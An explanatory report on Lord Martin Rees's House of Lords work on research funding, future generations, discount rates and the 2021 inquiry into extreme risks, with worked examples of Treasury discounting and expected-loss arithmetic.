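# Martin Rees in the House of Lords on AI and catastrophic risk, 2005 to 2026

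## Who is Lord Rees, and what can an independent peer do?

Martin Rees is a British cosmologist who has sat since 2005 in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. He is a crossbench peer, meaning he belongs to no political party. *Mr Martin Rees*, an entry in UK Parliament's historical archive, dates his title, Lord Rees of Ludlow, to 6 September 2005. He entered the House on 18 October, according to *Lord Rees of Ludlow*, his profile on the parliamentary tracking site TheyWorkForYou. That December he became President of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, and served until 2010. He was also Astronomer Royal, a largely honorary title, from 1995 to 2025, and Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, from 2004 to 2012.

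In 2012 Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge to research threats that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Rees had written about such threats before he had a seat in Parliament. His 2003 book *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States) argued that new technology, above all biotechnology, was giving small groups and even individuals a power to do harm that only states had held before. A laboratory accident could be as deadly as an attack, and environmental damage added to the danger. Rees gave present civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Summaries often report this as a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim. In an interview for UK Parliament's *Astronomer Royal Lord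 Rees of Ludlow* (2024), he predicted "a bumpy ride" through the century but thought that humanity would still be there at the end of it.

The same concern appears in much of his later work in the Lords, including his support for a future-generations bill in 2020 and his part in an inquiry into extreme risks. Parallel Parliament's *4 Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Cabinet Office* reproduces his speeches on both from Hansard, Parliament's official report of debates. He was still active in 2026. Westminster Brief's *Lord Rees of Ludlow* lists a speech on an AI Regulation Bill on 4 June.

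### Existential and extreme risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Extreme risk is a wider category that includes any risk of low or uncertain likelihood whose consequences would be severe nationally or globally. A cyberattack that blacked out Britain for a fortnight would be extreme but not existential, while an engineered pandemic might be either, depending on how many people it killed. Most of the dangers Rees has raised in Parliament are extreme risks.

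Planners commonly treat a risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Suppose a failure has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any year and would cost £1 trillion. Its expected cost is £1 billion a year, the same as that of an accident that happens every year and costs £1 billion. Governments find it much easier to prepare for the yearly accident. In evidence that appears in UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning*, the biosecurity specialist Piers Millett told peers that this is because people who think in five-year terms get caught up in likelihood and forget impact, so they set aside events that are too large to ignore. Calculating an expected cost also requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for an event without precedent.

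### What a crossbench peer can and cannot do

A peer can speak in debates, question ministers, sit on committees, propose amendments to bills and vote on them. A peer can also introduce a private member's bill, which comes from an individual member and goes through the same procedures as other public bills, according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates Assisted Dying Bill at second reading*. Such a bill seldom becomes law unless the government supports it.

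Many Lords debates, including take-note debates on a subject or a committee's report, end without a decision. Members do not vote in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and is open to all peers. UK Parliament's *Threats to UK biodiversity at heart of Lords debate* (2024) says that general debates are meant to draw the government's attention to members' concerns. A minister replies, though the reply may amount to a polite refusal.

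Even the House of Lords as a whole has limited power to stop a determined government. It can reject, delay or block a bill, but the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, notes that it very rarely rejects one at second or third reading, the votes on a bill's principle and on its final text. Peers considering a rejection must ask whether it would undermine the elected House of Commons. The Parliament Acts also allow the Commons to pass most bills without the Lords' consent after about a year. As a crossbencher, Rees can vote without instructions from a party manager, but he also has no party whose votes he can bring with him.

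Independent members have more influence on committees, which can summon witnesses and whose reports the government answers by convention. Rees has served on the Lords Science and Technology Committee more than once. In 2015 he helped write its report on the electricity system, and he was again a member when he spoke in *Long-duration Energy Storage (Science and Technology Committee Report)* (Rees, 2025).

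In his 2024 interview with UK Parliament, Rees argued that the Lords suits scientists better than the Commons, because someone who has spent 20 or 30 years in research is probably too late to start in full-time politics but can sit in the Lords while still working in their profession. He credited the House with improving British law on bioethics. His main example was the rule that allows research on human embryos only up to 14 days, which came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The government had appointed that committee from outside Parliament, so the example is better evidence for the value of expert deliberation in general than for what a single peer can achieve.

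### In the Lords before 2017

The record of Rees's first years in the House is thin. UK Parliament's historical archive lists no contributions from him, but only because it stops in 2005. One second-hand source is an article in Science in Parliament (2008), which attacked the medicines regulator for licensing claims about homeopathic products without ordinary scientific evidence. It cited what the President of the Royal Society, then Rees, had told the Lords about homeopathy and the placebo effect.

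The government had cut the science budget by less than researchers feared, but in a speech on 8 June 2011, Rees (2011) warned of a "dangerous feedback" in which a small fall in Britain, while other countries were spending more, would put off talented people out of proportion to the money saved. He pointed to graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which had just won a Nobel Prize for two Russian-born physicists at Manchester. He also objected to using "impact" to decide individual grants. Every scientist wants to have an impact, he said, but even in medicine the benefits arrive 10 to 25 years after the research, and in other fields the lag can be decades. A grant committee cannot measure something so slow and diffuse.

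Rees spoke repeatedly about universities. In *Higher Education* (12 November 2012), he defended higher education as a public good against a purely managerial view, and in *Higher Education Debate* (9 April 2014), he complained that the system had grown enormously while staying "too homogeneous". He also took part in the debates on the Higher Education and Research Bill, which Parallel Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Education* dates to December 2016 and January 2017. That bill created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body over the country's research councils, and many of his later complaints were about UKRI. In a July 2014 debate on assisted dying, Rees (2014), in *Assisted Dying Bill [HL] Debate*, stressed how few people the bill would cover, since it applied only to those of sound mind and firm intent who had a terminal disease.

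Rees was speaking about catastrophic risk in the Lords by 3 November 2015. Outside Parliament he had been writing about it for more than a decade, most recently as a member of an Oxford commission on future generations, for which Rees (2013), in *We must guard against global catastrophes*, urged society to prepare for the risks of an interconnected world. His 2015 speech was on a report about whether Britain had enough generating capacity to avoid blackouts. In *Electricity System Resilience (S&T Committee Report)*, Rees (2015) said that losing the lights would be the least serious effect of a blackout, since computer systems, city infrastructure and tall buildings all stop working without power. He considered National Grid's method of assessing the danger careful and transparent, but said it "underweights the most devastating risks". A mechanical or cyber fault can cascade from one part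 of a network to the next. He cited a scenario developed by Cambridge's business school with Lloyd's, in which a blackout in the eastern United States caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed paying "a higher insurance premium" by keeping fossil-fuel power stations open longer as a safety margin. He accepted that this would raise carbon emissions in the short run. He wanted more nuclear power because he doubted that carbon capture would spread widely by 2050. Two weeks earlier he had told the House that the state was spending £2 billion a year on decommissioning the Sellafield nuclear site, while the National Nuclear Laboratory could spend only a few tens of millions on research.

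Neither these two speeches nor the one from 2011 mentions AI. But the danger Rees described in 2015, a fault spreading through systems everyone has come to depend on, is the one he later associated with AI.

### Research funding and ARIA

The doubts about measuring impact grew into a broader argument about how the state should fund science. Speaking in Grand Committee on 9 September 2020 about a committee report on university research funding, Rees said that some "nerds", himself included, will become researchers whatever happens. But he argued that a world-class university also needs ambitious young people who have other options, and that they increasingly see academic life as insecure, bureaucratic and badly paid. He added that Britain produces about a tenth of the world's best science, so it also needs enough expertise in every field to notice and use the other nine-tenths.

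He then discussed how long research can take to become useful. The inventors of the laser in the 1960s drew on ideas that Einstein had published decades before, and could not have foreseen its use in eye surgery or DVDs. Universities are poorly placed to run long development programmes, partly because of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic assessment of university research that helps to determine funding. Rees wanted more dedicated laboratories for such work, particularly in energy. Four years later, Rees (2024) still criticised the REF in *Science and Technology*, calling it "very damaging" because it discourages risky or slow projects.

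In 2021 the government proposed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a small stand-alone funder of ambitious research that would be free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Rees supported the aim but had doubts about the design. In *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, he pointed out that ministers had only recently placed UKRI above the research councils, and had that year added two advisory bodies above that. He thought it unwise to create another organisation before those changes had settled. He also wanted ministers to fix existing institutions first, because they spent 50 times as much as the government planned for ARIA.

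Rees's argument depends heavily on that ratio. If UKRI and ARIA got the same value from each pound, a 2 per cent improvement at UKRI would be worth as much as everything ARIA did. But Rees does not believe research money yields even returns. In the same speech he put the difference in pay-off between the very best research and the merely good at "hundreds of per cent", which is a reason to think that a small agency free to back unusual projects might produce far more than its share. Even if each pound at ARIA achieved three times as much, however, UKRI would need to improve by only 6 per cent to match it, a modest target if its procedures are as wasteful as he believes.

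Rees proposed instead a ring-fenced fund inside UKRI to support projects in ARIA's style, with lighter controls from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. ARIA's supporters, as Rees described them, regarded UKRI's bureaucracy as chronic and wanted to let a lucky few escape it. Rees replied that government regulations had caused much of the trouble, so the government could loosen them. The disagreement was over whether ministers would loosen their control of part of a large public body, or would do so only for a new body with its own statute, and Rees put that question directly to the minister. The government kept to its design, and Parliament passed the bill in 2022 with ARIA as a separate agency.

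Rees returned to the subject on 7 June 2023, when Grand Committee debated a report that he and his colleagues on the Science and Technology Committee had written about the government's ambition to make Britain a "science and technology superpower". He said that unstable policy and a rapid turnover of ministers were undermining that ambition, and that the constant measurement of output encouraged young academics to avoid risky research and neglect their teaching. He also said it should have been a higher priority than creating ARIA to "render less vexatious the bureaucracy of UKRI". He again gave UKRI's budget as 50 times ARIA's, but in November he told the House it was 25 times.

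Holmes (2023), a fellow member of the committee, wrote up the debate two days later in *House of Lords Debate on the Government's Science and Technology Superpower Ambitions*. Holmes noted Rees's remark about ARIA and set out the minister's reply at some length, but recorded no answer on ARIA or on UKRI's bureaucracy. The minister said that the new science department had absorbed the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, and that the cabinet committee on science would go on meeting under the Prime Minister without publishing its minutes. He also pointed to the government's "suite of strategies" and to more money for Innovate UK, which supports business research.

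Peers got further on Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that includes the European Research Council. Rees called the case for rejoining the council overwhelming, and several others pressed the minister on membership of the programme. The minister said only that talks were continuing and that Britain would launch its own scheme, Pioneer, if it could not get fair terms. Britain joined Horizon in January 2024. Rees was one of many who had argued for membership, which the Royal Society also supported. He had made his case on ARIA again in a speech on 14 November 2023. In the same speech he commended a report by Tony Blair and William Hague that called for a restructured UKRI, less auditing of universities and an end to the Treasury's close control of science spending.

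## How has he argued for future generations, and what became of the bill?

On research funding, Rees complained that officials judge results over too short a period. In 2019 he made a similar complaint about public policy as a whole, in two speeches about today's children and people not yet born.

Rees gave the first on 24 January 2019, in a debate on climate change. He said that if the world carried on as before, nobody could rule out catastrophic warming later in the century, with long-term changes such as the melting of Greenland's ice cap making some regions uninhabitable. Some economists apply a standard discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits, and "in effect write off what happens after 2050". They therefore rank climate policy below quicker ways of helping the world's poor. Others think standard discounting is wrong here and society should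 pay an "insurance premium" now against the worst cases.

Rees defended the premium by imagining that astronomers had tracked an asteroid and found a 10 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth in 2100. He thought there would be a consensus to start at once on deflecting it or limiting the damage, rather than to wait 50 years on the grounds that people would then be richer and the asteroid might miss. He also pointed to radioactive waste, for which the rules require a repository to prevent leaks for 10,000 years. He said this policy applies an essentially zero discount rate, which he found ironic when the country cannot plan the rest of its energy policy even 30 years ahead.

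To indicate the premium's size, he cited a commission co-chaired by Adair Turner, which had estimated that reaching zero carbon worldwide within 40 years would take an extra $900 billion of investment a year, about 0.6 per cent of world output over the period. Cutting Britain's emissions would reduce the global total by less than 2 per cent, so Rees wanted the country to use its strength in research to make clean energy cheap enough for countries such as India.

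Rees gave the second speech on 20 June 2019, in a debate that the crossbencher Lord Bird had secured. In *Policy-making*, Rees (2019) observed that a child born that day had a high chance of living beyond 2100. He argued that anyone who cares about that child's generation should think the premium worth paying. He cited the economists Stern and Weitzman for the view that the standard discount rate suits a developer planning an office building with a 30-year life, but not climate change. He did not expect politicians to act unprompted, since they gain little by asking for sacrifices that mainly help distant countries decades later. He said campaigners had to create a "clamour" among voters, and he also wanted institutional changes.

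### What discounting does to distant harm

The Green Book is the Treasury's guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of government proposals. Its supplement, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), sets a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent for years 76 to 125. Suppose, in an example that is not Rees's own, that £1 million of damage at today's prices will occur 80 years from now. Discounting over the first 30 years reduces that to about £356,000, the next 45 years to about £94,000 and the last five to about £83,000. On these rates, a department would be wasting money if it spent £100,000 today to prevent the damage.

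Rees was exaggerating about 2050, at least by the Treasury's measure, because harm 30 years away still counts for more than a third of its full value. He was much closer to the truth about 2100, when harm counts for less than a tenth.

The Treasury's 3.5 per cent discount rate has three parts. Half a percentage point is for impatience, the preference for having good things sooner. One point is for catastrophic risk, meaning disruptions that appraisals do not normally include. The other two points are for the wealth effect. The Treasury expects consumption per person to grow by 2 per cent a year, and it assumes that an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. The wealth effect is the best argument for standard discounting, because if our descendants will be much richer than we are, heavy spending on their behalf transfers money from poorer people to richer ones.

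Rees answers this by appealing to "insurance". A household buys fire insurance even though it will probably pay in more than it gets back, because the money arrives when the household has lost most. In the worst cases Rees had in mind, people in 2100 would not be richer, so the wealth effect would shrink or reverse. The allowance for catastrophic risk also makes little sense for preventive measures. A new road's benefits can reasonably be marked down because a disaster may make the road useless, but a preventive measure is valuable because that disaster may happen.

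Freeman and Groom (2026), two economists whom the Treasury commissioned to review its discount rates, have since proposed a rule along these lines. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* recommended a somewhat lower rate for ordinary projects and a much lower one for "social insurance", meaning projects such as pandemic preparedness whose benefits are greatest when society is doing badly. When HM Treasury set out the review's terms, it described earlier complaints that the existing rate undermined schemes with benefits far in the future. The recommendations are independent advice and not Treasury policy.

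| Discount rates (years 0–30, 31–75, 76–125) | What £1 million of damage in 80 years counts for today |
|---|---|
| HM Treasury, standard: 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% | £83,000 |
| HM Treasury, leaving out impatience: 3%, 2.57%, 2.14% | £118,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects: 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | £121,000 |
| HM Treasury, effects on life and health: 1.5%, 1.286%, 1.071% | £341,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance: 1.5%, 1%, 0.75% | £394,000 |
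| No discounting | £1,000,000 |

The Treasury already asks officials to leave impatience out of the calculation for proposals that extend more than 50 years ahead, because Stern's 2006 review of climate economics concluded that impatience does not justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth away from future people. This makes only a modest difference, as the table shows, while treating a project as insurance makes a far bigger one.

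Rees's two illustrations support him less directly than he suggested. If the asteroid would cause £10 trillion of damage, a 10 per cent chance of impact in 80 years is an expected loss worth about £83 billion today at the Treasury's standard rates. Ordinary discounting would therefore justify a large deflection programme if it was likely to work. The example gives good reason to take unlikely disasters seriously, but it does not show that the discount rate is wrong.

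The rule on nuclear waste is a fixed safety standard, not the result of a discounting calculation. Even at 0.86 per cent a year, the lowest rate in the Treasury's tables, discounting would make harm 10,000 years away count for practically nothing. The rule forbids one generation to leave a certain kind of danger to another, regardless of how little that harm counts after discounting. This suggests a different way to protect future people, through legal duties, as Bird proposed in his bill.

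### The all-party group

Near the end of his January 2019 speech, Rees praised some Cambridge students whose initiative had led to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. All-party groups are informal bodies of MPs and peers with a common interest. They can hold meetings and lobby ministers but have no formal powers.

According to CSER (2017), the group grew out of research by three students, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, into how other countries represent future generations. They chose an all-party group because it would have direct access to Parliament but be independent of the government. The Labour MP Daniel Zeichner became its chair and Rees one of its officers. Rees told the inaugural meeting that governments seemed to plan further ahead in medieval times than they do now. The students created the group in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament on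 22 January 2018. They ran its secretariat, which CSER hosted. In a statement that CSER (2018) published for the launch, Rees called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency".

On 19 July 2018 Rees chaired the group's meeting on how to make AI safe. He asked the audience to consider how AI would look from the 22nd century, which some of them might live to see. According to CSER's summary of the talks, the speakers disagreed about what to expect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House, predicted that narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, would advance steadily. He thought people would lose control by building systems too complex and interconnected to understand or secure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw a real chance of a superior general AI within a few decades, and said that research on keeping such systems under human control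 had far too little money. He also worried about an international race to build them.

Joanna Bryson, another computer scientist, was more concerned that AI would increase inequality by making individual workers easier to replace. Shahar Avin of CSER told the meeting that algorithms spread too easily to regulate, but that governments could more easily control computing hardware because it is unevenly distributed around the world. He said governments would first need to know much more about how people were using that hardware.

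The group later claimed some credit for the Lords inquiry into extreme risks. It also backed Bird's bill, and Bird thanked it by name when the bill passed the Lords.

### Lord Bird's bill in 2020

Bird founded the Big Issue, the magazine that homeless people sell on the street. He told peers he had spent 25 years helping people in crisis before he realised he should have been preventing the crises. His Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill followed a Welsh law of 2015. An earlier attempt lapsed at the 2019 general election, and he introduced the bill again on 8 January 2020.

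The version in Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) would have required public bodies to meet wellbeing objectives, publish assessments of how their proposals would affect future generations and account for what they spent on prevention. It would also have created a Commissioner for Future Generations and a joint committee of both Houses, and required companies to consider their effect on national wellbeing.

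Peers debated the bill on 13 March 2020, as the coronavirus was spreading through Britain. Rees (2020), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, supported it and asked for two changes that ministers could have made without it. He wanted the Green Book to give more weight to what happens after 2050, and the National Risk Register, the government's published assessment of possible emergencies, to cover risks further in the future.

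He ended by saying "We need more cathedral thinking", and gave the example of Ely Cathedral, near his home. Its builders thought the world was a few thousand years old and might not last another thousand, yet they began a building they knew they would not see finished. Modern tower blocks typically have a planned life of 50 years.

Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, took up the point about discounting. He said the Treasury's rate had been 8 per cent for years, and at that rate £1 million of damage in 80 years counts for only about £2,100 today. He overstated the effect of the newer 3.5 per cent rate, telling the House that it reduced £1,000 of benefit to £700 after five years and to almost nothing after 20. The correct figures are about £842 and £503.

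The minister, Lord True, liked the phrase "cathedral thinking" and said the Chancellor would review the Green Book. He still opposed the bill, which he considered too broad, and had reservations about creating a new public body and new duties. Some of the bill's supporters also had doubts. Lord Howarth asked who would hold such a powerful commissioner to account. Lord Aberdare, a trustee of the National Library of Wales, had seen the Welsh law do some good there but wanted the British bill to cover fewer organisations. Baroness Andrews wanted a stronger bill, because the Welsh commissioner lacked the powers to do much of what she wanted.

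The House gave the bill a second reading, but it had not reached its committee stage when the session ended, according to UK Parliament (2020).

### The later versions

Bird reintroduced the bill on 20 May 2021, the third time it had received a first reading, according to Big Issue's *Future Generations Bill takes first step towards becoming law*. According to Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), the new version replaced the single commissioner with a commission and added a public consultation to help set national goals. It also required one minister in each department to promote future generations' interests, and extended the work of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, to cover those interests. The bill's stated purposes no longer included the duty on companies.

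At second reading on 25 June, most speakers welcomed the bill, but the objections were sharper than in 2020. Lord Moylan called it anti-democratic because it would set up machinery to stop people voting for what they wanted. Lord True said that commissioners serving seven-year terms might entrench one view of the future, and that departments might leave long-term thinking to them. He also could not see how courts would enforce the duties. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, considered enforcement in the High Court one of the bill's main strengths. He said the Welsh duties were too vague and had no proper means of enforcement, and that without enforceable duties the electoral cycle would always take priority. The government disliked the powers that would have made the bill effective, so it was hard to satisfy both men.

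Lord Flight argued that the biggest events, such as Covid, come as surprises. Lord Bourne, a fellow Conservative, countered that a government exercise in October 2016 had rehearsed a flu pandemic and found too few ventilators, but no action followed. Lord Lilley took the economists' side of the argument about discounting. He said that even on Stern's most pessimistic assumptions, people in developing countries would be six times richer in a century, and asked why poor people should be kept poor for longer to help their richer descendants. Whitty had argued in 2020 that growth alone would not give future people the means to cope with climate change and lost biodiversity. Rees's point about insurance concerns the cases in which a forecast like Lilley's turns out to be wrong.

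Several supporters had said that the bill needed simplifying, but nobody tabled an amendment, so the House dispensed with the committee stage on 10 November 2021. The House passed the bill on 4 February 2022 and sent it to the Commons. Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, sponsored it there, but it got no further than the second-reading stage, according to UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). Lord Brooke, a Labour supporter of the bill, had correctly predicted in June 2021 that the Commons would not find time for it.

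Bird introduced the bill again in July 2022, but that version stopped after its first reading, according to its UK Parliament page. He has remained active on other legislation, including a 2026 Act on universal credit, but Parallel Parliament's *Bill Debates* lists no later speeches by him on a future-generations bill.

Rees spoke only once on any version of the bill, on 13 March 2020. He did not speak at any stage of the 2021 bill, and the 2022 version never reached a debate.

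## How did his proposal become an inquiry into extreme risks, and what did it change?

Rees had more success with his own proposal for a Lords inquiry into how Britain assesses and plans for disasters. He had set out much of the case on 5 July 2018, in a debate on how the authorities should communicate with the public in emergencies. In *Terrorism*, Rees (2018) told peers that within a few days of losing electricity "our cities would be uninhabitable and anarchic". He saw a similar danger in air traffic control, international finance and the other networks people relied on, where one rare breakdown could wipe out years of gains.

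Rees gave two reasons why governments prepare too little. People respond sensibly to the risk of fire because they often hear of fires and can estimate the chance of one, but they come to believe that an unprecedented event will never happen. Politicians are also reluctant to spend money on preparations that will probably prove unnecessary. He said that governments which had prudently stocked up for a predicted flu epidemic had faced unfair criticism when some of the stock went unused.

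Part of the speech was about overreaction. After the 2011 tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, the authorities evacuated everyone within three kilometres, then 20, then 30, with too little regard for where the wind was carrying the contamination. Some people had to move three times. Rees said that trauma and illnesses such as diabetes had proved worse for the evacuees than the radiation risk, and that elderly residents should have had the option of staying at home. He feared that British guidelines would require an equally drastic evacuation after a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive laced with radioactive material. He wanted experts to reassess the guidelines before any attack, since nobody would hold a balanced debate just after one.

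### The pitch to the Liaison Committee

Special inquiry committees investigate one subject for about a year, report and disband. The House of Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's committees, chooses the subjects from members' proposals. Its *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020) is the transcript of a hearing on 13 July 2020. Rees spoke last, after Lord Moynihan had asked for an inquiry into sport and recreation, and Lords Ravensdale and Browne of Ladyton for one into the government's plans for net zero emissions.

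Rees began with Covid-19. The 2017 National Risk Register had treated pandemic flu as a serious threat but estimated that a new virus would cause up to 100 deaths. He repeated a maxim from his 2018 speech, that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable, and applied it to electricity grid failures, cyberattacks, laboratory accidents, bioterrorism and massive releases of radiation. He wanted the inquiry to ask whether the register was adequate, whether the country was putting enough money and expertise into preparation, whether the Treasury's discount rate suited such spending, and whether ministers were planning properly for international co-operation. Twenty-one peers had already expressed interest.

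The figure of 100 deaths was powerful but incomplete evidence. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the inquiry's report, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the inquiry, compared the figure with some 211,000 deaths. He also pointed out that the government had ranked a pandemic in the top tier of security risks. Planners had foreseen a pandemic but prepared for the wrong virus, so ranking separate dangers more carefully would not have been enough.

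The peers mostly asked about the inquiry's limits. Earl Howe noted that a committee of both Houses was already examining biosecurity, and asked Rees not to examine what had gone wrong over Covid-19. Lord Judge did not want to obstruct the Lords committee studying the pandemic. Rees assured them both that his inquiry would not address it. Baroness Hayter asked whether a risk register would cover an American president who undermined people's faith in government. Rees agreed that this was a serious worry but thought it beyond a one-year inquiry. When Baroness Walmsley asked about horizon scanning, the search for early signs of new dangers, Rees warned that some assessments, such as those of terrorism, depended on classified information.

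### Working the insurance sum

Howe also asked whether the inquiry would look at what the government does about a risk after identifying it. Rees replied that it would, and that the country was clearly doing too little. He said that multiplying the probability of these disasters by their consequences gives an insurance premium of "billions or tens of billions". He called current spending "peanuts in comparison".

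He gave no figures for the calculation. Suppose each disaster he listed would cost Britain £1 trillion. If the chance that one of them happens in a given year is 1 in 100, the expected loss is £10 billion a year. At 1 in 1,000 it is £1 billion, and at 1 in 10,000 it is £100 million. Rees's range therefore requires a combined chance of at least 1 in 1,000 a year. That is easy to believe for the whole group, since Covid-19 alone cost the government well over £300 billion, and one such pandemic a century would mean an expected loss of more than £3 billion a year.

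The result differs a hundredfold between the first and last of these probabilities, and there is no reliable way to choose between them. Rees told the committee that no one could call the probability "terribly low", but he was giving a judgement rather than a measurement.

He also went too far in saying that the country should spend the whole premium on prevention and preparation. How much is worth spending depends on how much risk the money removes. A £2 billion programme that cut the yearly chance of a £1 trillion disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 would save an expected £5 billion a year. If it cut the chance only to 1 in 110, it would save about £900 million, less than half its cost. Rees's calculation is a good argument for looking seriously at the dangers he listed, but it doesn't show how much to spend on them.

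### The committee and its witnesses

The House appointed the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 15 October 2020, with Arbuthnot, a Conservative, as chair. Its 12 members included Rees and Browne, whose net zero proposal had competed with Rees's. Browne and another member, Lord Robertson, were former Defence Secretaries. According to the committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the members questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions. They also read the Official-Sensitive version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the restricted document on which the public register is based, so secrecy limited them less than Rees had expected.

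On 13 January 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021) heard evidence on technology. Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge centre for research on AI, objected to treating AI as one more entry on a list. He said a committee studying steam engines 200 years ago might have worried about explosions and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of cities. He suggested starting from outcomes to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of essential infrastructure, and asking how new technology might make each more likely.

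Simon Beard of CSER, which Rees had helped to found, criticised the official risk assessment for looking only at the immediate future and neglecting risks that arise from whole systems. He also objected that outsiders could not review it because it was classified. He said a national biosecurity strategy had recommended general preparations, such as stockpiling protective equipment, but policy had followed the risk assessment, which concentrated on flu.

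Rees's only question in the session was whether attackers and defenders in cyberspace would enter an arms race in which AI helped both, and whether widespread expertise in AI would make attacks worse. Beard replied that the race had been going on for 30 or 40 years. He said that people were the weakest point in most defences, and that AI was getting better at deceiving them and at finding out things they thought nobody knew. The committee had treated AI as a case study, but none of the 30 recommendations that the government later answered was specifically about AI.

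The all-party group for future generations claimed some credit for the inquiry and may have helped Rees find supporters, but he mentioned neither the group nor CSER when he made his proposal. Answering for the government in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, Neville-Rolfe (2023) described the report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees.

The case that CSER influenced the committee's conclusions is stronger. Browne was a visiting researcher there, and all of Beard's criticisms have close counterparts in the report. But local emergency planners also struggled to get information because of secrecy, and Cave had complained about isolated lists of risks. *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, by Cambridge researchers, drew attention to the systemic nature of extreme risk and its relationship with global justice. The committee embraced the first point,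 but none of its 30 recommendations concerned the second.

### What the committee found

The committee published its report on 3 December 2021. It found that the government's system was too secretive, too centralised and biased against unlikely events with severe consequences. The risk assessment looked only two years ahead and considered most dangers separately, although a failure in one network could quickly bring down others.

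Assessing risks over two years makes a persistent danger look small. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 2 per cent chance of happening within two years, but an 18 per cent chance within 20. The committee proposed assessing risks over five years as standard, and also over 15 years if they were unlikely, slow-moving or especially serious.

The committee also concluded that officials cannot accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks, and that plotting likelihood against impact may create false confidence. This undermines the first step in Rees's insurance sum. The committee proposed relying less on forecasts and more on general resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from a shock whatever its cause. For example, a hospital with its own power supply is better off in a storm or a cyberattack, and planners don't need to know which is more likely.

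One of the report's case studies was the Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire, where part of the spillway collapsed in August 2019 and about 1,500 people had to leave their homes. The spillway should have coped with a once-in-10,000-year flood, but it failed in one slightly milder than a once-in-a-century flood. The reservoir had complied fully with the law. The police had a plan showing where the water would go and which roads to close, but only because the county's Local Resilience Forum, a partnership of emergency services and other public bodies, had happened to spend some surplus money on it.

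The committee's most ambitious recommendation was for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit departments and publish its own assessments. Rees's proposal had raised the question of the Treasury's discount rates, and the committee agreed with him that they favoured short-term gains and discouraged spending on risk. It recommended a spending target for resilience.

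### What the government adopted

The government replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). Ministers accepted nine of the 30 recommendations, agreed "with the principle" of 18 and rejected two. They left the remaining one, a new name for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, to another review. Even accepting a recommendation could commit the government to little, since one of the nine asked it only to consider a training course. On the spending target, ministers agreed with the principle of investing in resilience and promised further work.

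Ministers said they had already identified many of the improvements through their own reviews of the pandemic and other reports, so the inquiry was not responsible for everything they accepted. Its influence is clearest on the risk assessment, which officials were revising at the time. Committee members discussed it privately with ministers twice, and the Cabinet Office considered their proposals alongside a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering.

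The government published a resilience framework in December 2022, and Rees responded on 12 January 2023. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, Rees (2023) welcomed its plans for a head of resilience equal in rank to the National Security Adviser, an annual statement to Parliament, a training academy and a national programme of exercises. He said much would depend on the first head's credibility and on whether the Chancellor would provide the money. He expected the cost to be "probably quite modest", far less than the tens of billions he had mentioned in 2020. The two estimates are compatible, because a training academy costs far less than strengthening a power grid, but Rees did not say how much of the larger sum the country still needed to spend.

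Rees also wanted more than the framework offered. He called for a Cabinet-level minister responsible full-time for resilience, and for an independent statutory institute, like the Climate Change Committee or the Office for Budget Responsibility, to tell Parliament whether ministers' claims were true. He thought the country should plan perhaps 20 years ahead, because the threats from engineered pandemics and cyberattacks were rising each year. The Cabinet Office had agreed to assess some risks over as long as five years, but considered estimates for malicious risks too uncertain beyond two, so it kept the shortest horizon for the dangers that worried Rees most. Its doubts about the estimates were reasonable, but a department can plan for a cyberattack in 2040 without estimating its probability.

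The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee ceased to exist when it published its report, so it could not press the government on any of this. Five years later another special inquiry, with none of the 2021 members, examined many of the same issues. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) described the government as apparently complacent and the country as underprepared. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists the committee's main recommendations, several of which are similar to those of 2021.

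| What the committee recommended in 2021 | Government's answer in 2022 | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A ministerial committee on threats and hazards | Accepted | Adopted; the government had set one up before it replied |
| A new Biological Security Strategy | Accepted | Adopted in 2023 |
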